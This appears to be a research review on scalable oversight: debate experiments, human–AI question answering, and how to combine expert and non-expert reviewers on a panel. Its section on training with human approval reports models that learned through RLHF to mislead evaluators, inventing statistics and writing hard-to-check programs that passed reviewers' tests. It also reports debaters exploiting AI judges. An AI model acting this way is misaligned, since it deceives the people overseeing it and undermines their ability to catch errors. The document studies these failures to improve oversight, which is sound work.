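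### Debates with nothing hidden

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested non-experts, recruited through Prolific, without hiding a text from them. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

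Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group, consultancy left accuracy about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after), although people became more confident. This is better evidence than the story experiments that debate can help people who lack knowledge. But the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6% isn't far above chance. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and didn't have domain experts verify them. The questions were about facts, so the judges didn't have to follow a long chain of reasoning or find a missing step.

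Confidence helped somewhat to separate good judgements from bad ones. Across the debate experiments that Carro and colleagues pooled, people were right 61% of the time after reading a debate. Judgements made with confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. An organisation could let non-experts decide the cases they feel sure about and send the rest to a specialist, though a quarter of the confident judgements would still be wrong.

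*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a related test on people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. With debate, they judged 70.1% of factual claims correctly. AI judges assigned human-like personal profiles and beliefs scored 78.5%, perhaps because the models started with more of the facts.

Debate did not reliably help the AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Results for AI judges are therefore a poor guide to how human non-experts will perform, and vice versa.

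The "weak judges" in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* are all AI models, not people with little training. One AI model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, which had no critic. In three of the five combinations of models they tested, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. This was mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. In the other two combinations, the critic made no difference.

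The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful combinations, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge summarised the critic's opinion rather than testing it. These judges did much less checking of their own once a critic was involved. The critic's opening statement provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. The researchers acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a general rule.

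That study did not test whether people also check less when a critic joins in, but it is plausible, because jargon made laypeople more inclined to defer to experts and an AI critic can produce plenty of it. But critics have helped people in simpler tasks. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia and colleagues) describes an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read AI-written critiques.

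### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) let people question an AI model while answering hard multiple-choice questions. People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts, so the result seemed to show that non-experts could find the weak points in an AI system's answers.

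Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging pattern. On questions of factual knowledge, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination were exposing errors, one might expect longer conversations to go with better answers.

They suggest that people may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answer to the others. This could produce a higher score than the person or the model would get alone, without anyone evaluating an argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the model gets 75 right, including 20 of those 30. The person answers the 30 and copies the model on the other 70, where it is right 55 times. Together they score 85, ten more than the model alone.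 If a newer model also answers all 30 correctly, the person no longer improves on the model's score.

The message counts don't prove that this happened. People also ask more questions about hard problems, which they are more likely to get wrong anyway. The explanation also doesn't cover the other half of the experiment, which used questions about stories. The pairs beat the model there too, but conversation length had no clear relation to whether the answer was right.

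The distinction matters when choosing evaluators. Someone who corrects an AI system because they happen to know a fact is acting as a domain expert on that fact, whatever their job. People catch fewer errors this way as AI systems learn more facts. Catching an error by examining the argument is a more general skill, and the reanalysis weakens the evidence that Bowman's participants had it.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

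Recchia and colleagues designed their first experiment so that people couldn't rely much on what they already knew. The 192 participants answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, and ended up slightly less accurate than the model, GPT-3.5, which is now long outdated. They could not use the internet, but they received advice on how to question the model, such as clearing the conversation and asking again to see whether it contradicted itself. They typically spent about seven minutes on each question.

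Each person had one question that the model had answered wrongly when the researchers asked it directly. People's final answers were correct on 72 of those 192 questions (37.5%), below the 50% expected from random guessing. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must have been right on about 82% of the questions the model had answered correctly.

Even the 37.5% overstates how often people caught an error. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations and found that in 20 the model had given the right answer this time. In four, the participant seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant. Six people had learned nothing useful, one already knew the answer, and one had broken the rules by consulting another source. In the other 40, or 21% of the cases with an error to catch, people had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several questions, or both.

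Non-experts can find contradictions, and some of these participants did it well. But an AI system that has a consistent false belief, or is good at deceiving, would pass the same questioning because it wouldn't contradict itself.

Participants' accuracy correlated only weakly with their scores on tests of numeracy (0.25) and formal logic (0.15), and had no significant relation to their scores on two other reasoning tests. Larrick and Feiler may still be right to suspect that some people are generally good at evaluating evidence, but tests like these would not be very useful for selecting a review panel.

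### Seeing arguments for both answers

Half of the participants read the model's argument for each answer before they began questioning it. This resembles a single-round debate. These participants were 73% accurate overall, compared with 69% for those who saw no such arguments, but the difference could be due to chance.

The arguments helped on the questions the model had got wrong. If they made no difference to the other questions, the improvement was about 16 percentage points. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The result fits earlier research with AI judges, in which Kenton and colleagues found that an opposing argument helped most when the first model was wrong.

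The arguments also made people trust the model less. Judging by the average change in their estimates, someone who began undecided would have ended up about 83% sure of the model's answer without the arguments and 74% sure with them. Because the model was usually right, the people who trusted it more gave more accurate probabilities on average.

A review process could use this result without hiring anyone new. If an AI system says that a patient can take the full dose, reviewers could also require it to write the best case that she can't. The opposing argument might mention the factor of 0.85, which would at least give a librarian something to look up. This helps only if the AI produces the relevant objection, and GPT-3.5 was arguing for answers the researchers already knew were the only two possibilities.

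### When research increased confidence in wrong answers

Participants in the first experiment had little time and nowhere to check facts. For the second, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, participants gave an initial estimate, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, gave another estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and then made a final judgement. The AI was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

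Many of the explanations contained claims that a non-expert could check. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The AI's answer depended on one word meaning "cry" and another meaning "scream", and anyone can look up both words in a dictionary.

Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. The list didn't improve their accuracy, which was 73%, compared with 74% for the other participants. Both groups did about as well as if they had always accepted the AI's answer. The lists also did not significantly improve accuracy on the answers the AI got wrong. Experts later judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

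More worryingly, people were more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research than before, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group, whose members earned $15 for every correct answer on top of their basic pay. The research had some value, since people did become more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, but it should have lowered their confidence in the wrong ones.

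Recchia and colleagues think people may have grown more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any claim in the explanation. In the dosing example, a careful reader could confirm the formula's name, inputs and arithmetic, and grow more confident with each check, without asking what the explanation left out.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the people with AI help, but their scores varied much more. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. This suggests that seeing the AI's answers pulled people's accuracy towards the AI's own, which would be a problem if a company hired them to find the AI's errors. But ten people are too few to show that hiding the answers improves anyone's work.

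Of the 116 people in the two parts of the study, 16 reported professional experience or advanced study in medicine and ten in law. Neither background significantly affected people's confidence in the right answers. But the analysis averaged each person's results over all the subjects, including contract law and Lojban, so an advantage that people with a medical background had on surgery questions might not show up in the average. The analysis also can't show whether people with these backgrounds caught different errors from the other participants.

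Recchia and colleagues point out that this bias can occur even when an evaluator hasn't read the AI's answer first. Someone evaluating a highly capable system may guess its answer and assume that answer is probably right. Recchia and colleagues also knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a leading model. Carro's more recent experiment doesn't fill that gap, because its consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

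### Training on human approval

All these experiments treated the AI system's errors as fixed. But if developers train a system on people's judgements, those judgements also influence which errors it makes later. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict the ratings, and then train the first to give answers with high predicted ratings. The first model can learn to do this by giving correct answers or by giving answers that only look correct.

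In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested which of these happened with two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. Thirty-five freelancers who were experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and could see the passage. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

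The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model on people's ratings from Khan's experiment and another on the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI answers. They rewarded the programming model if its program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers that evaluators rejected, before training | After training |
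|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings from Khan's experiment | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

After training, the models' answers were hardly any more correct, but people approved them more often. The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained models' answers. They used the full three minutes on the passages both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for being correct, it misled people far less often, so the flawed reward seems to have caused the problem.

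Training made the models better at avoiding the signs of error that people look for. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent. It also supported wrong answers with invented evidence, including statistics on the economic benefits of open-access publishing that led one evaluator to agree with a wrong answer. The programs became harder to read, and incorrect ones passed all of the three to five tests that evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58%, but the evaluator's own tests made the trained model's program look better.

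Some of these errors were visible in the text. An evaluator with more time and a habit of checking quotations could have searched the passage for the invented one, regardless of how much they knew about publishing.

Later research on training has used AI judges. Carro and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) improved accuracy in mathematics by training debaters against a weaker AI judge, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that training by debate reduces such exploitation, compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. One instruction in that study addresses gap-filling by requiring the judge to mark a solution incorrect if it relies on an advanced result without proving it, even if the result may be true. A human reviewer could follow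 the same rule. These studies don't show whether the errors that survive training on people's ratings would get past a different group of people.

### Would different evaluators find the errors that remain?

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that training an AI system on human approval concentrates its mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. If so, a second group of reviewers with different weaknesses should find errors that the first group missed.

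Suppose the explanations from a company's AI system contain 50 wrong doses and 50 misreported sources. Lay raters catch 5 of the wrong doses and 40 of the misreported sources, and training removes everything they catch. Of the 55 errors left, 45 are wrong doses, so the company should hire a pharmacist next. If pharmacists had rated the same output instead and caught 45 wrong doses and 20 misreported sources, 5 wrong doses and 30 misreported sources would remain. A librarian might then find more errors than another pharmacist would. If this argument is right, non-experts become more useful as companies pay more specialists to train their models.

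In Wen's results, the models were wrong about as often after training as before, but their errors were harder to notice. The example assumes instead that training removes the errors raters catch and leaves the others unchanged. A tangled program is harder for everyone to check, including people who had no part in the training. The question-answering models were also trained on one group's judgements and then misled another group. Both groups were probably ordinary readers with similar weaknesses, so this doesn't rule out an advantage for a very different group, but it does show that new evaluators won't necessarily see what earlier ones missed.

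Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability, and they list this as a limitation. None of the studies described here tested the argument directly, which would mean training one copy of a model on non-experts' ratings and another on experts' ratings, then having both groups look for errors in the output of each. If the argument is right, the experts' advantage should be smaller on the copy trained on experts' ratings, and non-experts should find more errors there that the experts miss.

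### Questions on which experts disagree

Some errors may persist because even experts can't agree that they are errors. *Automated alignment*, which is mainly about using AI systems to do safety research, gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about a more advanced one. Breaking a research question into smaller parts can still help if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but the paper leaves open how often that is true.

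Adding a non-expert wouldn't settle a disagreement among specialists about whether an experiment is relevant. There is no accepted answer to score anyone against, so nobody can tell whether the non-expert has caught an error or raised a false alarm. The non-expert might get the specialists to state an unspoken assumption, which would be useful even if they still disagreed.

Experts can also agree and be wrong. The paper cites nineteenth-century physicists' widespread belief in the luminiferous aether, a substance thought to carry light waves. Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity led physicists to abandon it. Other physicists corrected the error with new evidence and a new theory, not by rereading the old arguments.

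The paper proposes two kinds of task for testing oversight methods. The first uses problems that experts find easy to check and non-experts find hard, with the experts' verdicts as the answer key. As in sandwiching, these tasks can't reveal errors that all the experts missed. The second uses research projects that already have a result but are too recent for the AI to have learned about. Later results can show that a widely shared expert judgement was wrong, so the second kind is better for finding out what non-experts add.

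### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have given domain experts and non-experts the same debates about flawed answers. Michael, Khan and Carro all used judges who knew less than the debaters, and none included a comparison group of specialists. Recchia's studies used experts to prepare questions and check answers, but not as a group of judges.

Such an experiment could start with the wrong solutions in *FindTheFlaws*, which are annotated with their errors, and add misreported sources, internal contradictions and missing steps that experts tend to fill in. The researchers would randomly assign pharmacists and librarians to read either the explanation alone or the explanation with a debate about it, and ask everyone to say what was wrong. Each explanation would need several judges from each group, so that the researchers could compare the errors librarians catch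 with those a second pharmacist catches.

Debate might make the librarians redundant, because a debater could point out that the trial included nobody over 60, and the pharmacist would no longer have to think of opening the link. But a pharmacist who already believes that older people tolerate the drug may dismiss the objection as a technicality, while a librarian takes it seriously. The two groups would then still disagree after hearing the same arguments, and the reasons they gave would show whether the pharmacists' knowledge had led them to dismiss the objection.

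## Calculations and experiments on mixed panels

A company that employs one pharmacist to check AI explanations and can afford one more checker could hire a second pharmacist or a librarian. A pharmacist is the better checker, but the first one may already have found most of the errors a second would find. None of the experiments described so far compared these two choices. Simple arithmetic shows what such a comparison would have to measure, and research on teams and software inspection gives some idea of the likely result.

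### What a second evaluator adds

Call the first expert E, the non-expert N and the second expert F. If a pair catches an error whenever either member does, then

P(E or N catches it) = P(E catches it) + P(E misses it) × P(N catches it | E misses it)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". Replacing N with F changes only the last term. N therefore adds more catches than F when

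P(N catches it | E misses it) > P(F catches it | E misses it)

Neither person's overall detection rate appears in this rule. All that counts is how they do on the errors that E missed.

In the example, 20 of the 100 AI explanations were flawed. The expert caught 14 of these (70%) and the non-expert caught 8 (40%). Suppose F would also catch 14.

| Second evaluator | E's six misses that they catch | Detection rate of the pair |
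|---|---|---|
| N, who finds only errors that E found | 0 | 70% |
| N, if misses are independent | 2.4 on average | 82% |
| N, who finds everything that E missed | 6 | 100% |
| F, who can find only one of the six | 1 | 75% |
| F, if misses are independent | 4.2 on average | 91% |

Misses are independent if E missing an error doesn't change the probability that the other person will miss it. In that case the person with the higher detection rate always adds more, and F adds nine percentage points more than N. The argument for hiring N depends on experts tending to miss the same errors. If F can find only one of the six, N is the better choice if N can find at least two.

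This could happen if the explanations contain different kinds of error. Suppose 12 of the 20 flawed explanations have errors that need domain knowledge to catch, and the other 8 have errors visible in the text. An expert catches all 12 of the first kind and has a 25% chance of catching each visible error. The non-expert catches an average of 1 of the 12 and 7 of the 8. Their overall rates are still 70% and 40%, but now all six of E's misses are visible errors. On average, F would catch 1.5 of them and N about 5. E and F together would therefore catch 78% of the errors, while E and N would catch 96%.

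The same overall rates are just as consistent with the opposite result. If E's six misses were all subtle dosing errors, N would catch none of them, while a second pharmacist might catch several.

### False alarms and cost

A second evaluator also adds false alarms. E wrongly flags 5% of the sound explanations and N wrongly flags 20%. If these mistakes are independent, together they would wrongly flag 1 − 0.95 × 0.80, or 24%, of the sound explanations. That is about 19 of the 80, compared with 4 for E alone and about 8 for two experts.

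With independent misses, N therefore adds 2.4 catches and about 15 false alarms, while F adds 4.2 catches and about 4 false alarms. N looks much better if the experts tend to miss the same visible errors, but it still adds about three false alarms for each extra catch, compared with about two and a half for F.

Non-experts are usually cheaper, so suppose three cost as much as one expert. If E and three non-experts all missed flaws independently, they would catch 94% of the flawed explanations, slightly more than two experts would, but they would also flag 51% of the sound ones. The 94% is probably too optimistic, because three librarians are likely to share some weaknesses too. Adding people helps most when each brings different material, as the Twitter users did with their pictures.

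### Three ways to combine verdicts

A panel needs a rule for turning its members' opinions into a decision. It could reject an explanation if any member flags it, or take a majority vote. It could also reject an explanation if either expert flags it, but send a flag from the non-expert to an expert, who must answer it.

The table applies these rules to two experts and one non-expert. For the rule that requires an expert to respond, it assumes that the expert accepts 80% of the non-expert's correct flags and 10% of the wrong ones, both invented figures. The "shared weakness" column uses the example in which experts catch few of the visible errors.

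| Rule | Detection rate, independent misses | Detection rate, shared weakness | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert alone | 70% | 70% | 5% |
| Two experts, either can flag | 91% | 78% | 10% |
| Anyone can flag | 95% | 97% | 28% |
| Majority vote | 66% | 76% | 2% |
| An expert must answer the non-expert's flag | 94% | 93% | 12% |
| The same, but the expert dismisses every flag | 91% | 78% | 10% |

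If panel members miss errors independently, the majority vote catches fewer errors than one expert working alone, because two people have to notice each error and the non-expert often can't supply the second vote. A majority vote makes sense if false alarms are very harmful, but it is a poor way to use someone hired to catch errors that others miss.

Letting anyone flag an explanation finds the most errors but also rejects more than a quarter of the sound explanations. Requiring an expert to answer each objection keeps most of the benefit with far fewer false alarms, so it looks like the best compromise. But its advantage over two experts comes entirely from the expert's willingness to accept a correct objection.

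The assumed 80% may be far too high. The pharmacist who answers the librarian's objection about the trial probably has the same knowledge that led both pharmacists to pass the explanation, and may dismiss the objection for that reason. Most of the mathematicians who had accepted the disputed calculus proof kept their verdict when they saw an objection to it. If the expert dismisses every flag, the panel catches only the errors that two experts would catch without the librarian.

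An expert who dismisses a flag will also usually be right. In the example, 16 of the non-expert's 24 flags are false alarms. If the AI improves until only 2 explanations in 100 are flawed, the same non-expert will raise about 20 flags per 100 explanations, and on average fewer than one will be correct. An expert who rejects them all without reading them will be right 96% of the time.

### Teams that mix knowledge and ignorance

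Niknafs and Berry ran two experiments on whether a team benefits from including people who know nothing about the subject. Their 40 teams of three had to think of requirements for a word processor that handles both left-to-right and right-to-left writing, as in a Hebrew document with English technical terms.

Niknafs and Berry chose this subject because people tend to know it well or hardly at all. Their earlier pilot used a university admissions system, but even students who said they knew nothing about admissions turned out to know something. Computer scientists from the Middle East were likely to know about mixed-direction text, while others in North America were not. Each team heard a half-hour lecture on the subject and then spent half an hour typing ideas. Niknafs and Berry judged which ideas were relevant and feasible without knowing which team had produced them.

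| Team members ignorant of the subject | Median number of feasible ideas | Mean number of feasible ideas | Average number of computer science students in the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 | 5.05 | 1.0 |
| One | 3.5 | 4.60 | 1.9 |
| Two | 3.5 | 4.20 | 2.0 |
| All three | 4.5 | 6.35 | 3.0 |

The medians rise with the number of ignorant members, but the means don't, partly because one fully informed team was unusually productive. Teams with no informed members had the highest median, so even the medians aren't evidence for mixing. Those teams also consisted entirely of computer science students, and a background in computing or software engineering significantly increased the number of feasible ideas.

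In their abstract, Niknafs and Berry call the results inconclusive but say they give some support to mixed teams. That support came from the first experiment and from charts of the data. When they analysed both experiments together, the mix had no significant effect by itself on any of their measures.

They suggest that an ignorant team member may need enough self-esteem to ask basic questions without worrying about looking stupid. They didn't measure this, but it could matter on a review panel, where a librarian might keep quiet in front of two pharmacists.

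A brainstorming team can also easily ignore a bad idea, while a review panel has to investigate a false alarm. Niknafs and Berry list the inspection of requirements documents as a subject for future research.

### Giving readers different roles

Software researchers have tried to make inspectors find different errors without hiring different kinds of people. In *perspective-based reading*, each inspector takes a role, such as tester or user, and produces something suited to that role while reading. For example, a tester writes test cases. Researchers hope that inspectors will find fewer of the same errors and so more errors in total.

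Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the perspectives really different?*, tested this with 30 fourth-year engineering students at Lund University in Sweden. Ten read as users, ten as designers and ten as testers. Half of each group read a 17-page description of a cash machine, with 29 known defects, and the other half read a 16-page description of a parking garage system, with 30.

The roles made no significant difference to how many defects the students found, which ones they found, or how quickly. When students in one role found a defect, students in the other roles tended to find it too. Between them, the students found 24 defects in each document, including ten that students in all three roles found.

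The published counts also give an estimate of the quantity in the rule for adding an evaluator. On average, a student found 24% of the defects, and a second student would have found about 20% of those the first missed. To the nearest percentage point, this figure is the same whether the two students had the same role or different ones. Assigning different roles therefore seems to have added nothing beyond the benefit of a second reader.

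The figures also show that some defects were hard for everyone. If the students' misses had been independent of each other, 15 students would together have found about 98% of the defects in a document. They actually found 83% in one document and 80% in the other.

Regnell and colleagues report a simulation suggesting that 30 readers were enough to detect fairly small differences between the roles. But the simulation assumed ten readers per role for the same document, and the experiment had only five. The students also had similar training, so the result is weak evidence about pairing people with different training, such as a pharmacist and a librarian. It does suggest that telling similar people to read differently may not be enough.

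Professional developers did benefit from roles in a larger study. In *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (1999), Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich had 60 developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany inspect code to which a colleague had added typical defects. Each developer used a checklist for one piece of code and a role for another. The researchers then combined the findings of two people at a time. In the pairs using roles, one person read as a tester and the other as an analyst who had to describe what the code does.

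In three runs of the experiment, pairs with roles found roughly 9, 13 and 15 percentage points more of the defects than the same pairs with checklists. They also spent less time per defect. The smallest of these gains could have been due to chance, but the combined result was highly statistically significant.

The gain may not have come from the difference between the roles. Testers and analysts had to write things down as they read, which the checklist didn't require, and developers tended to report a better understanding of the code when they had read it in a role. A pair of testers might have done just as well, but the study had no such pairs.

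In an appendix, Laitenberger and colleagues argue that a reduction in overlap can't explain why roles help. A hypothetical example shows why overlap alone is a poor guide. Suppose two checklist readers work independently and each has a 50% chance of catching any error. On average, both catch the same 25% of the errors, and together they catch 75%. Now make each reader responsible for a different half of the errors. If each catches 90% of their own half and 40% of the other, their overlap rises to 36%, but together they catch 94%. If each catches only 60% and 30%, their overlap falls to 18%, but together they catch 72%, less than with the checklist.

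A company that assigns the librarian to check references should therefore look at how many errors the panel catches in total, not at how rarely the librarian and the pharmacist agree. Separate assignments help if people get much better at checking their own part without neglecting the rest too much.

Regnell and colleagues summarise nine earlier experiments on giving inspectors specific roles or types of defect to look for. Five found an advantage over less structured reading, while three that compared similar methods found no advantage or mixed results. In a study at NASA, individual developers who read familiar documents in a role did no better than with their usual method. But when the researchers combined individual results into simulated teams, the teams with roles did better, as one would expect if the roles had led people to find different defects.

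Adding more people brings diminishing returns. Laitenberger and colleagues describe an experiment by Porter and others in which two inspectors found significantly more defects than one, but four found only slightly more than two did.

### A theorem about diverse groups

People sometimes cite a mathematical theorem as proof that a diverse group will beat a group of the most able individuals. Lu Hong and Scott Page published it in 2004. In their model, a group looks for the best solution to a problem. One member improves the current solution as far as they can, then another continues from there, until nobody can improve it further. The theorem depends on several conditions:

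- All members agree on how good each solution is, and nobody ever replaces a solution with a worse one.
- No member can find the best solution from every starting point.
- Whenever the group has not reached the best solution, some type of problem solver could improve on the current one.
- One type of problem solver is better on average than all the others.
- The groups are large enough, and their members come from a much larger pool that can contain many copies of the same type.

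Under these conditions, a large enough group picked at random will outperform an equally large group of the best individuals in the pool.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that this result is trivial and has no useful implications for diversity in real groups. The theorem compares the ability of one problem solver with that of every type combined. If the pool is large enough, its best individuals are all copies of the single best problem solver. They all get stuck in the same places, so the group does no better than one of them. The random group is large enough to include every type, and by assumption some type can always make progress.

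If the second expert on a review panel were a perfect copy of E, they would catch none of E's misses, and anyone who caught even one would be a better choice. Real experts differ from each other, and the students at Lund found about a fifth of what a fellow student had missed. The similarity between two pharmacists has to be measured in an experiment because it can't be derived from the theorem.

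Two of the other conditions also exclude problems that real panels have. One is that some type of evaluator can always improve the result, which means that someone can catch every error. The other is that all members agree on what counts as an improvement, which means that the pharmacist never dismisses a correct objection.

### Experts who noticed an AI's errors and kept their ratings

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment on what people do after they notice an error. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first scored the videos alone. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores.

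The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away on a five-point scale. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors. Their analysis covers 26 of these errors, all recognisable from the video without outside knowledge.

On average, the raters disagreed with 44% of the planted errors (the detection rate) and 10% of the AI's correct scores (the false alarm rate). They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. But they changed their own scores in only 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% of cases where it was correct.

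Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI score without changing their own rating. This isn't necessarily a failure, since a rater who had already given a good score had no reason to change it. When raters did change their scores on planted errors, only 17% of the changes moved towards the AI's wrong score. More importantly for a panel, most of the raters' objections would not have been visible in their final scores. The researchers know about these objections because the form had a separate question about agreement.

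The raters' scores also became more alike after they saw the AI's. A measure of their agreement, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.38 to 0.50 when the researchers hadn't altered the AI's scores. Their accuracy improved as well, though no comparison group rated the videos twice without the AI. Greater agreement helps if the aim is a consistent grade, but it leaves a panel with fewer independent opinions.

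A panel may need knowledge that none of its members has. One biology video wrongly placed DNA copying in the first stage of meiosis, the division that produces eggs and sperm, when it happens before meiosis begins. All 12 raters accepted the explanation at first, though one said they didn't know enough biology to judge it. The AI caught the mistake. The study's "experts" had teaching experience, but not necessarily in biology, so a biology teacher would probably have caught it too.

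### Designing a panel

The case for having panel members write down their judgements before they talk is fairly strong. Regnell and colleagues describe three experiments, in Maryland, Bari and Strathclyde, in which meetings of inspectors produced no net increase in defects found. The groups found some new defects but lost some that individuals had found beforehand. A study of professionals at Lucent Technologies confirmed the Maryland results. An error that only one person noticed seems especially easy to lose this way, although the summary doesn't list which defects were lost. The developers at Bosch lost very few, so the problem isn't universal. These were all software inspections, but writing down a verdict first takes little effort in any field.

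There is weaker evidence for having the librarian check the references and the pharmacist check the doses. In the Maryland experiment, students told to look for certain types of defect found more of those types and about as many of the others. The Bari experiment used the same documents but did not reproduce this result. No study described here divided the work between domain experts and non-experts according to what each is good at. Dividing it this way seems sensible, but a company should have some explanations checked without the division to see whether the panel catches more errors with it.

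To decide whom to hire, a company could plant errors in a set of explanations, have E, F and N each check the set, and compare how many of E's misses F and N each catch. Dong and colleagues show that people can be tested with planted errors during otherwise ordinary work, but they didn't use the results to choose a panel, so the support for this suggestion comes from the arithmetic.

The test would have to be fairly large, because a small one could easily lead to choosing the wrong person. If E misses 30 of 100 planted errors and N catches 12 of those 30, N's estimated rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. With 400 planted errors, at the same rates, the margin would be about 9 points.

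A company can also estimate the number of remaining errors without planting any, using the overlap between what two people find, but the formula assumes that their misses are independent, which is what the company needs to find out. Software inspectors sometimes use this method, called *capture–recapture*, which ecologists use to count animals. If E finds 14 errors, N finds 8, and 6 are the same, the simplest version estimates the total as 14 × 8 ÷ 6, or about 19, close to the example's true total of 20. But if E also finds all 8 of the errors that N finds, the estimate is 14, and the company will think that nothing is left when six errors remain. If they share only 2, the estimate is 56.

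Finally, a panel should record the flags it dismisses, because objections can easily be lost. This happened in an automated system that Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied in *Catching One in Five*, where an AI judge monitored a chatbot taking food and drink orders. The judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 test conversations, but all 220 passed the company's quality check. The check responded only to crashes and a few fixed tests, and nobody had connected it to the judge's notes.

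The judge's scoring form was also a problem because it had categories for brand voice, personalisation and understanding the customer's intent, but none for errors in the order itself. Of 114 notes about the customer's basket or order confirmation, 113 were filed under "brand voice". A librarian would have similar trouble reporting a misquoted trial on a form with only the options "medically correct" and "medically incorrect".

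A useful record would include the sentence the non-expert objected to, the expert's answer, and the evidence for that answer. For a claim such as "The abstract says participants were aged 18 to 60", the evidence should be a quotation from the abstract, not the pharmacist's opinion of the drug. The company could also send a sample of dismissed flags to another expert without revealing the first expert's answers. No experiment described here tested whether these steps improve a panel's decisions.

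Planted errors can help here too, because the company already knows which objections to them are right. If the librarian flags a planted error and the pharmacist dismisses the flag, the panel had the right answer and rejected it. Counting such cases would replace the invented 80% with a measured figure.
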